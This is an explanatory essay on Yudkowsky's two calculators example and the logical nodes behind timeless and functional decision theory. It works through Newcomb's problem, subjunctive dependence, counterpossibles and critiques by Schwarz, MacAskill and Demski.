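# The two calculators example and logical versus causal dependence in timeless and functional decision theory

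## Two calculators, one sum, and a correlation that inspection does not remove

The two calculators example is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims. Two calculators, far apart, are about to compute the same sum. Someone who has examined both machines but has not done the sum does not know what either will display, but she expects the displays to match. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, used the example to argue that a theory of rational choice needs a way to represent the unknown results of computations. Two theories developed from that idea. In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as though she were setting the output of the computation she carries out, wherever it runs. In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with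 Nate Soares, an agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results.

The example exists in three versions, which are easy to confuse. In a 2009 post, Yudkowsky put the calculators on Mars and Venus, where both compute 123 × 456 and show 56,088. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives the full argument, with calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune that multiply 678 by 987. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) puts them on opposite sides of the globe and uses 6288 + 1048 = 7336. It compares these calculators, which may differ in design, to an agent and a person who predicts her, in order to introduce the relation called subjunctive dependence. The argument in this section depends on inspecting the calculators, which happens only in the 2009 and 2010 versions.

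### Newcomb's problem

The dispute behind this example concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take the opaque box alone, or both. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor has already left, and the opaque box is now either full or empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

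Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should judge an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. News that one took only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. News that one took both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the visible $1,000, or $11,000, so an evidential theorist takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should judge an act by what it would cause, and the act cannot change whether the predictor filled the box yesterday. If the probability that the box is full is p, taking one box yields p × $1,000,000 on average and taking both yields $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a causal theorist takes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the term "auspicious" for one-boxing and "efficacious" for two-boxing.

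The two camps agree that the choice and the prediction are correlated and that the choice does not cause the prediction. Yudkowsky thought both theories went wrong because they could not represent this kind of correlation, and he began his correction with a case in which nobody chooses anything.

### Causal graphs and screening off

He set out to repair the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version of the causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Such a graph implies which variables are independent of each other. The key idea is screening off, which means that two correlated variables become independent once one learns the value of whatever explains their correlation.

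The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights. But both are ill on 7.3%, because they eat at the same restaurants and the food is sometimes bad. On a night with bad food, each falls ill with probability 0.8, and both do with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. On a night with good food, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. So anyone who already knows whether the food was bad learns nothing more about the lady's health from hearing that the man is ill.

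The Causal Markov Condition is the general rule that a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its effects. One can also write a graph as equations, with each variable a function of its direct causes and a background term u that covers whatever the graph leaves out. The rule then requires the background terms to be independent. If neither of two variables causes the other, but they stay correlated after one has learned everything that causally precedes them, the graph is missing something.

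Yudkowsky first illustrates such a gap with a case where the missing thing is physical. He rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes to Outer Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, a helper rolls a second die and adds the two numbers. A graph that treated the two sums as independent would give a probability of 1/144 to a sum of 10 in Mongolia and a sum of 4 on Neptune. That combination is impossible, because a sum of 10 in Mongolia means that the slip shows at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. Adding the first die roll to the graph as a common cause corrects the error. In this case, inspecting the slip removes the correlation. If it shows a 4, each sum is equally likely to be any number from 5 to 10, whatever the other sum is, because only the two local dice rolls remain uncertain and they are independent.

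### The sum that nobody has done

The next example replaces the dice with two calculators. Both will display the product of 678 and 987 at five o'clock on Tuesday, and they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. Before then, the inspector visits both, checks them transistor by transistor, and concludes that each will multiply those two numbers, but she does not do the multiplication herself. To keep the numbers simple, Yudkowsky tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

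The inspector lacks a different kind of knowledge from the kind the helpers lacked. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a person who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. The output may depend on a coin toss the person did not see, and thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell. Alternatively, the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the person has not yet done. This second case is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, and thinking reduces it. The inspector could resolve hers without looking at the machines again, by multiplying 678 by 987 to get 669186. The last digit is 6 because 8 × 7 is 56.

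A statistician may object that the product is a fixed number, so it has no probability of being 669186. Yudkowsky replies that a die already rolled and sealed in an envelope is just as fixed, and few people refuse to give odds on it. The collisions inside a churning barrel of 30 red and 10 white balls may also determine in advance which ball is drawn, and the 75% probability we give to red measures our ignorance of those collisions. He adds that he tossed a coin to decide which of the two products to list first, so even the objector should allow a 50% chance that the first one listed is correct.

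His strongest reply is a forced choice between two gambles. In the first, the chooser is shot if the product is 669186. In the second, she is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which gives her a one in sixteen chance of surviving. A sensible person who has not calculated the product takes the first gamble. She would die, since 669186 is the right answer, but she chose well given what she knew. Many choices of this kind would determine a number, close to 50%, that guides her actions as a probability does.

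This seems enough to show that a decision maker needs graded beliefs about sums. Yudkowsky also claims that the Dutch book argument applies to such beliefs. According to that argument, anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that she is certain to lose.

The argument counts against him here, because a bookmaker can exploit a bettor just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor does not, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Someone who has done the multiplication and knows that the product is not 669168 can sell the inspector, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is, and she is certain to lose. By the standard test, her 50% is therefore a fault. The ordinary laws of probability also rule it out, since they require her to be as sure of every arithmetical truth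 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a weaker test. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, and require only that no trader who computes efficiently and risks a bounded sum can make unbounded profits over time. They proved that a computable procedure can meet this test, and called such a procedure a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem. Logical induction supports the inspector's practice more than her particular number, because its guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account impractical. In 2010, Yudkowsky had left the choice of starting probabilities open, advising only to "ask a human mathematician".

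### A node for the unknown answer

If we accept the inspector's 50%, her graph must explain why she expects the displays to match. Yudkowsky first distinguishes an algorithm from a computation, two terms that programmers often confuse. An algorithm, such as multiplication, is a template whose output varies with its inputs. A computation, such as 678 × 987, is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, so it has a single output. He assumes that the same computation has the same output everywhere. Two machines that both multiply may therefore show different numbers, but they must match if they work properly and both carry out 678 × 987.

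His graph has six variables:

| Equation | What the variable stands for |
|---|---|
| F = f1(u1) | the factory that made both calculators |
| CM = f2(F) | the state of the calculator in Mongolia |
| CN = f3(F) | the state of the calculator on Neptune |
| OP = f4(u4) | the unknown output of 678 × 987 |
| OM = f5(OP, CM) | the number on the Mongolian display |
| ON = f6(OP, CN) | the number on the Neptunian display |

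The factory explains why the machines are alike. OP is the logical node, a variable that stands for the unknown output of a computation. Yudkowsky calls its value the "Platonic output". Neither the machines nor the multiplication is random. The term u4 represents only how the inspector divides belief between 669186 and 669168.

Take OP away and the trouble appears. The displays then have no common ancestor except the factory, and the inspector has already examined everything through which the factory could affect them. The graph therefore implies that

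P(OM, ON | CM, CN) = P(OM | CM, CN) × P(ON | CM, CN).

Without OP, each display independently has a 50% chance of showing 669186, so the chance that both do is 25%. The inspector would put it at about 50%. There is also a 50% chance that the displays disagree, which she regards as nearly impossible. Closer inspection cannot help, because there is nothing left for her to observe.

Yudkowsky puts the difference in money. The values below treat each prize as the whole payout and assume that both machines work.

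| Ticket | Price | Average payout without OP | Average payout with OP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $25 | $0 |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

Tickets on a single display do not distinguish the two graphs. A person who left out OP would gladly pay ten cents, or even $20, for the $100 ticket, although it cannot win. She would refuse to pay $2 for the last ticket, because she would see only three chances in four of collecting $2.10. But that ticket always pays, because Mongolia shows 669186 if that is the product, and Neptune shows 669168 if that is the product instead. The buyer makes ten cents either way.

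### Calculators that make mistakes

The 2009 version includes a case in which three fallible calculators work out 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator made an error. Applying ordinary probability to a graph with a logical node leads to the same conclusion.

Suppose, for illustration, that each machine errs independently 1% of the time, and that 56,088 and 56,086 are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. If the answer is 56,088, the chance of these three readings is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.009801. If it is 56,086, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.000099. The odds are 99 to 1 in favour of 56,088. A single reading of 56,088 would give the same odds, because the conflicting reading offsets one of the two that agree. With an error rate of 10%, the odds would fall to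 9 to 1.

Readings on some calculators also change what one expects of another, because they are evidence about the answer. At the 1% rate, a fourth calculator that nobody has read yet will show 56,088 with a probability of about 98%. Similarly, two patients with the same symptoms might change what one expects of a third who ate at the same table. Yudkowsky was not certain that this was the best way to model a faulty calculator. He also considered treating a damaged calculator as one that carries out some other computation, with uncertainty about which one.

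### Whether the number is a cause

Yudkowsky uses an arrow from OP to a display to show only that our uncertainty about computations has "causelike behavior", meaning that it follows the same rules of dependence, inference and screening off as uncertainty about physical causes. He rejects the reading that the product of 678 and 987 physically acts on the screen, and he makes no claim that computations exist in some Platonic realm. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise take no position on what computations are. We learn OP's value only indirectly, from a display, a hand calculator or a page of long multiplication. Once we know it, the two displays become independent again, apart from accidents such as a stray particle in a circuit.

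He also concedes that a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows everything that follows from her beliefs, would not need the node. After inspecting the machines, she would assign probability 1 to each display showing 669186. She would also assign probability 1 to both showing it, which equals the product of the two individual probabilities. The product rule that failed for the inspector therefore holds for her, so there is no correlation to explain.

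That concession weakens the objection to ordinary causal graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes objective probabilities when it discusses Reichenbach's principle that correlated events must be cause and effect or have a common cause. Given their complete states, working calculators have no objective chance of showing anything but 669186, so they are not a counterexample to the principle. A defender of the usual graphs can say that they describe the world correctly and that the inspector's problem is that she hasn't worked out the sum. Yudkowsky can accept this and still insist on the node, because someone who must bet before doing the sum needs a graph that fits what she knows.

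The node OP also works better than an arrow from one display to the other. Pearl's graphs distinguish seeing from doing. To work out the effect of forcing a variable to some value, one deletes the arrows that lead into it. If the inspector sees 669168 on an untouched display in Mongolia, she should expect 669168 on Neptune. If someone has rewired the Mongolian display to show 669168 regardless of the calculation, she should expect nothing new on Neptune. A graph with OP as the common source gets both cases right, while an arrow from Mongolia to Neptune would wrongly imply that the rewiring affects the display on Neptune. Nobody can rewire OP itself, since nothing anyone does will make 678 × 987 equal 669168. Yet TDT asks an agent to evaluate her options by imagining different values at this kind of node, the one that stands for the output of her own decision.

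## From matching displays to choices: subjunctive dependence

Calculators do not make choices. To get advice about choices from the example, Yudkowsky also proposed that an agent's graph should include a node for her own decision, and that she should treat this decision as the output of a computation.

Yudkowsky's reason is that Pearl's method deletes the arrows that lead into an action, which makes the action look as if it had no causes. Real decisions do have causes. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments by tossing a coin because a person's own choices tend to depend on everything she knows, including things that also affect the results. We predict other people's decisions by thinking about what produces them, and Yudkowsky argues that an agent should model her own decisions in the same way.

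### Andy and his simulation

His main case concerns Andy, a mind running on hardware that lets experimenters copy and rerun it exactly. At 7 a.m. they copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it a recording that describes Newcomb's problem, and watch what it chooses. If the copy takes only the opaque box, they put $1,000,000 in Andy's. Otherwise they leave his empty. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording, which truthfully tells him that the box is already full or empty, and he chooses.

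An observer could know Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. and still not know what he will do, because she has not worked through his reasoning. But she would expect Andy and the copy to choose alike unless the hardware fails. Their shared past does not screen off one choice from the other, just as the calculators' shared factory did not screen off one display from the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a logical node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices.

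Under TDT, Andy uses this graph too. He considers each possible value of the node. If the value is "one box", the copy took one box, the opaque box is full, and he gets $1,000,000. If the value is "both boxes", the opaque box is empty and he gets $1,000. The first payoff is larger, so he takes one box.

### What counts as subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares later called the relation that this reasoning relies on "subjunctive dependence". By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. If either system occasionally makes errors, the connection is weaker but still exists.

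They distinguish subjunctive dependence from a common cause by imagining calculators at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still match, although the machines and their designers share no relevant history.

Causal dependence, on their account, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down the number it displays. The display causes her to write that number, and she would have written a different one if the display had been different. This example fits their definition awkwardly, because the scribe copies the answer rather than computing it. It relies on the looser idea that one thing would have been different if another had been.

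Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. Replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) state the idea more boldly in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They consider an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin in another room. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Levinstein and Soares call the two outputs "subjunctively interdependent". They argue that the agent controls her own algorithm and therefore her twin's, because the two are the same. The 2017 definition describes how two systems relate to a function, whereas Levinstein and Soares claim that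 the agent controls what happens in the other room, which critics of FDT deny.

### FDT's rule and the Newcomb calculation

A CDT agent imagines changing her act, along with everything the act would cause, and holds the rest of the world fixed. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function, along with everything that subjunctively depends on it, and holds the rest fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules like this:

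- **CDT:** choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).
- **FDT:** choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here E is the average, V is the value of the outcome, and x is what the agent has observed. The "do" operation sets a variable and follows the arrows leading out of it. ACT is the agent's physical act, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function, given her probabilities P, her graph G and x.

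The rules also treat observations differently. A CDT agent updates her probabilities on what she sees, whereas an FDT agent uses it to pick which node to set, namely the one for her function's output given that observation. This makes no difference in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she sees nothing relevant, but it matters a great deal when she can see into the box.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 if the FDT agent sets her function's output to "one box", and 0.01 if she sets it to "both boxes". She therefore compares the same expected payoffs as an evidential theorist, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and takes one box. A CDT agent holds the contents of the box fixed and prefers to take both.

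FDT and EDT recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes a love of smoking and usually also a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A standard EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision.

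### From inference to advice

The argument from the calculators to one-boxing has five steps:

1. Reliable machines that carry out the same computation give the same output, however far apart they are.
2. An agent's choice is the output of a computation.
3. The predictor carries out that computation too, or something close enough to it.
4. The choice and the prediction will therefore almost always match, even for someone who knows all the physical history behind them.
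5. When the agent weighs her options, she should therefore imagine the prediction changing along with her choice.

Critics also dispute the claim that the predictor carries out the agent's computation, since a predictor might use different evidence. Even if the claim is true, the argument up to the match between choice and prediction concerns only what someone may infer. That is enough for an evidential theorist to take one box, but a causal theorist can accept all of it and still take both, because he thinks only the effects of his act should count.

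Yudkowsky acknowledges this gap, granting that one can use his graphs without following TDT and that a causal theorist watching Andy would infer Andy's choice from the simulation's. But he objects that the theorist stops using this knowledge when making his own choice. He imagines Bob, who has watched a thousand games and confidently expects a full box whenever a player takes only that box. When Bob plays, he treats his own choice as unrelated to the prediction, and Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks "he is a special case".

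To show the danger, he adds a button that takes both boxes and places a $100 bet, which pays $500 if the opaque box is full. Suppose the predictor has filled that box in 63 of the last 100 games. An agent who relies on that record alone will value the bet at 0.63 × $500 = $315 and press the button. The agent will probably lose the $100, because people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty. This does not refute CDT, because a causal theorist who expects to take both boxes can also expect an empty box and refuse the bet. Such a theorist uses the correlation to form beliefs but denies that it is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

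To a causal theorist, making a choice is like rewiring one calculator's display, which does not affect the other, while to an FDT agent it is like setting the unknown product that both displays show. The example cannot settle which comparison is right, because calculators make no choices and nobody can set the product.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to rule out the causal theorist's comparison of different acts with the prediction held fixed. In their view, someone who makes this comparison is imagining that her act changes while her decision function stays the same. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

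Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed their paper for a journal, rejects the description in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He says that a causal theorist who imagines taking one box also imagines that her decision function has that output, and supposes that the predictor got it wrong. This is a good reply when the predictor errs 1% of the time, because such errors do happen, but it is weaker in Andy's case, where the original and the copy can differ only if the hardware fails.

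### Winning and precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the last step mainly by arguing that FDT agents get more of what they want, which they call "utility achieved". Over many games against the 99% predictor, one-boxers end up far richer than two-boxers. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could also reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that would not make alphabetical choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision.

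Schwarz points out that the result depends on which people we compare. Among all players, one-boxers do better. But two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box was in the same state, whether full or empty. He thinks it is fairer to compare how people do in a given decision problem, however they came to face it, but he admits that he cannot prove this to someone who disagrees.

A second argument starts from a premise that causal decision theorists already accept. Before the predictor makes her prediction, a CDT agent would bind himself to take one box, because doing so would cause her to fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one were bound. They add that their agent gets the same benefit without having to foresee the problem or spend resources on a binding mechanism.

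Some causal theorists think it is rational to bind oneself before the prediction, but also rational for an unbound agent to take both boxes afterward. Their reason is that binding oneself early causes the box to be full, while taking one box later does not. The argument therefore works only for someone who already thinks the right choice should be the same before and after the prediction.

### When the other output is already known

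An objection from 2009 uses Yudkowsky's own account of the calculators. Once the inspector learns the product, the two displays become independent for her. Likewise, an agent who has computed another party's output can no longer treat it as uncertain and correlated with her own. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma has run her twin's program and found that it cooperates. She will get $1,001,000 if she defects and $1,000,000 if she cooperates. She also has information that her twin lacks, so the two may no longer be running the same computation.

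FDT agents nevertheless sometimes leave money behind when they know what the other party did. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only after predicting that the agent will leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who sees the million should still leave the $1,000. Assuming she would take both boxes if the million were missing, their method gives an average payoff of $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when she sees the million, and $11,000 for taking it. Those averages include cases in which the million is missing, even though she can see that it is there.

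The agent already knows the prediction, so uncertainty about it cannot justify this advice. The inspector linked the two displays because she did not know the answer, so the calculator example gives little support here. FDT needs a separate reason to count outcomes that the agent knows did not happen.

### Procreation

Schwarz devised a case in which counting such outcomes seems to make people worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have been born. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position has none and is happier.

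To use invented numbers, suppose a life without children is worth 100, a miserable life with them 40, and never existing 0. If FDT's answer were "no children", he would have had only a 10% chance of being born; if it were "children", he would certainly have been born. Under FDT, the expected value is therefore 40 for having children and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for not having them. The CDT agent takes his existence as given and compares 40 with 100.

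A reader objected that the case is impossible if father and son are certain to choose alike, since a son who decided against children could never have been born. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be only probable. On the invented numbers, a defender of FDT can still say that its answer produces the higher average, but only if the average includes possible sons who were never born. Men who actually face the choice are worse off if they have children.

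### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which the agent knows what each choice will bring. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she told the agent that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so her choice cannot affect how anyone treats her later.

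MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left even though she can see the bomb, because if her function's output were "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, there would almost certainly be no bomb, and she would save $100. He thinks this violates a basic principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: when someone is certain of her situation and of what each option will give her, she should choose the option with the highest payoff. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of such facts by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would be enough.

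One comment beneath the essay points out that it is ambiguous what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take Left. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and even a theory like FDT lets her take Right. MacAskill's result follows only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

Abram Demski defends taking Left in that version. He relies on updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. In this theory, an agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do given each possible observation, and judges it by the odds before the observation. An agent whose policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb will see one only if the predictor errs, which happens once in a trillion trillion cases. An agent whose policy is to take Right will pay $100 almost every time. The first policy is better on average unless the agent would pay more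 than $100 trillion trillion to avoid burning to death. Demski argues that these are the right odds to use because they are part of the problem's description.

MacAskill objects that judging by earlier odds would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Her earlier odds seem to imply that she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that, even by those odds, the policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like does better. This answers the sandwich example, since a policy can make full use of evidence, but it doesn't resolve the central disagreement about Bomb. Demski shows why taking Left is a good plan to have had, while MacAskill asks what the agent should do now that she knows she is the unlucky exception.

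### Commitment instead of choice

The two sides might be answering different questions. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to character. On that view, defecting against one's twin can be the right act even though one should be the sort of person who cooperates. He accepts that a good disposition can sometimes produce an irrational act.

A 2026 proposal goes further and treats FDT and its relatives as theories of commitment. Both sides agree that agents often do better if they bind themselves before a prediction. Under the proposal, an agent makes one general commitment now, to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. In Bomb, she would then take Left out of loyalty to that commitment, and she could admit that Right was the better choice in the moment.

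This makes FDT's advice easier to accept, but it changes the original claim. CDT supports such a commitment only because of its effects on later predictions. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has already left, so CDT gives an agent who never committed herself no reason to commit now. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should take one box anyway, because the prediction depends on the output of her decision function.

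## Supposing that a fixed computation had a different output

An FDT agent compares her options by supposing, for each one, that her decision function outputs it. But the output of a function on a given input is a mathematical fact. If hers outputs "one box", then its outputting "both boxes" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. So at least one of her suppositions is impossible. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible, and FDT gives advice only if some counterpossibles are true and others false. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

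### Not knowing a result and supposing it false

The calculators do not illustrate this kind of supposition. Before she multiplies, the inspector thinks that 678 × 987 may be 669168, and she rightly concludes that if it is, both machines will show 669168. Once she has worked out that the product is 669186, she can instead ask what the machines would show if it were 669168. Both might show 669168, because they display whatever the product is. Or their transistors might switch exactly as they do now, so that both would wrongly show 669186. Nothing she learned by inspecting the machines decides between these answers. FDT requires that the displays would follow the product, and the argument from matching displays doesn't establish this.

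Many agents who are still deliberating are like the inspector before the multiplication, since they have yet to work out what they will do. A defender might appeal to this, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on it. Their model agent, Fiona, can follow the argument for one-boxing, so she is almost certain that her function outputs "one box" and 99% certain that the opaque box is full. She still needs to know what would happen if she took both boxes, which she has almost ruled out, so she imagines that her function has the other output and that the box is probably empty.

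Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It was still open in early September 2026, when an OpenAI model proved the weaker result that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 186, according to *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Someone who asks what follows if the conjecture is false does not know whether it is, just as the inspector does not know the result before the multiplication. Success in that position shows that people can reason about results they do not know, which is a different skill from supposing that a known result is false.

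Another of their examples has since crossed that line. To show what FDT's suppositions should deliver, they mention the probability that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. Both were open in 2017. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Until then, the hypothesis might have turned out to be false. Anyone who supposes it false now supposes something she knows to be impossible, as Fiona very nearly does.

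### If everything follows

Schwarz doubts that mathematical practice helps FDT. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods in proofs by reductio. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that there are only finitely many, multiplying them all together and adding 1. The result must have a prime factor, but none of those primes divides it, so they weren't all the primes. People who argue this way accept any conditional whose "then" clause they can derive from its "if" clause, even if the "then" clause is a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work like this, we can derive both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended taking both boxes and that it would contain a million dollars.

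Supposing a different answer to the calculators' sum quickly leads to a contradiction. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, then 7337 would equal 7336, because ordinary addition still gives 7336. Subtracting 7336 from each side gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0. A full box would then hold the same amount as an empty one, leaving no basis for choosing between the options.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill raises a related objection by trying to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is false. The laws of nature rest on mathematics, so he thinks either mathematics as a whole would be radically different there or every proposition would be true. He ends up imagining a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has value. An agent who reasoned this way would find that every output except her actual one led to a worthless world, so almost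 anything she did would look like the best choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid both objections by giving the agent a graph that already specifies which variables change when a given output changes. She sets the node for the sum to 7337, changes the displays to match, and leaves the rest of arithmetic and physics unchanged, so she doesn't have to derive consequences from the false output or search for the nearest world. They first consider an operator that would take any logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it is true, but they admit that they cannot define it.

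The problem then becomes how to draw the graph. Pearl explains how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has explained how to infer the non-causal arrows FDT also needs. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory and are unsure whether anyone can solve it within Pearl's framework. Until someone solves it, the graph records the answers FDT requires without giving a reason to accept them.

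### What to hold fixed

Even with a graph, someone must decide how far a change should spread. Schwarz notes that philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But "FDT outputs A for problem P" is not about a particular time or place. Suppose FDT in fact outputs B for P and B′ for another problem P′. When an agent supposes that FDT outputs A for P, may she still assume that it outputs B′ for P′? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

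Suppose an agent is choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. A function that picked the $5 note might make a single odd exception, or it might get money wrong everywhere. If she imagines the second, she will count against the $5 note all the unrelated losses that other users of the function would suffer in other transactions.

A similar difficulty arises for mathematical facts outside the function. Suppose that a trustworthy observer has run a copy of the agent and has also worked out the thousandth digit of π. He tells her only that she takes one box if and only if the digit is even. Now she supposes that she takes both boxes. If she holds on to what he told her, the digit would have been odd, and she appears to control π. If she holds the digit fixed, what he told her would have been false. It is sensible to hold the digit fixed, but logic gives no reason to prefer this, because the digit,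 the output of her function and the link between them are all equally necessary. Causal arrows have a direction, but a logical inference can be run either way, so a graph for FDT has to contain directions that don't come from the mathematics.

### Coherence, and the argument that every theory has this problem

Schwarz also argues that an agent's probabilities become incoherent when she supposes a mathematical falsehood. While she imagines her function giving another output, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she could not work out any payoffs. But those axioms imply the output her function actually gives, and she now assigns that output a probability of 0. This violates the ordinary laws of probability, as does the inspector's 50%.

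This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the philosopher James Joyce's representation theorem covers EDT, CDT and FDT. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will choose as though maximising expected utility. Joyce left open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the three theories merely fill that gap in different ways.

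Schwarz replies that Joyce's representation theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent when she supposes something. The theorem also requires that an agent who supposes an act be certain, on that supposition, that she performs it. FDT violates this second condition even if someone modifies it to meet the first. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. FDT recommends refusing, because a reliable blackmailer would probably have left you alone if your function's output were "refuse". So in most of the scenarios that make refusing look good, nobody blackmails you and you have nothing to refuse. FDT therefore cannot simply adopt Joyce's theorem, though Schwarz does not think a decision theory needs a representation theorem.

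In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski answers the coherence objection with logical induction, which lets a reasoner have orderly beliefs without knowing everything those beliefs imply. But he says that so far logical induction has produced only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional". The agent treats "my function outputs 'both boxes'" as news and asks what else it would make likely. This approach is closer to EDT, and it agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general. It also becomes less useful as the agent grows certain of her output. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they have no formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

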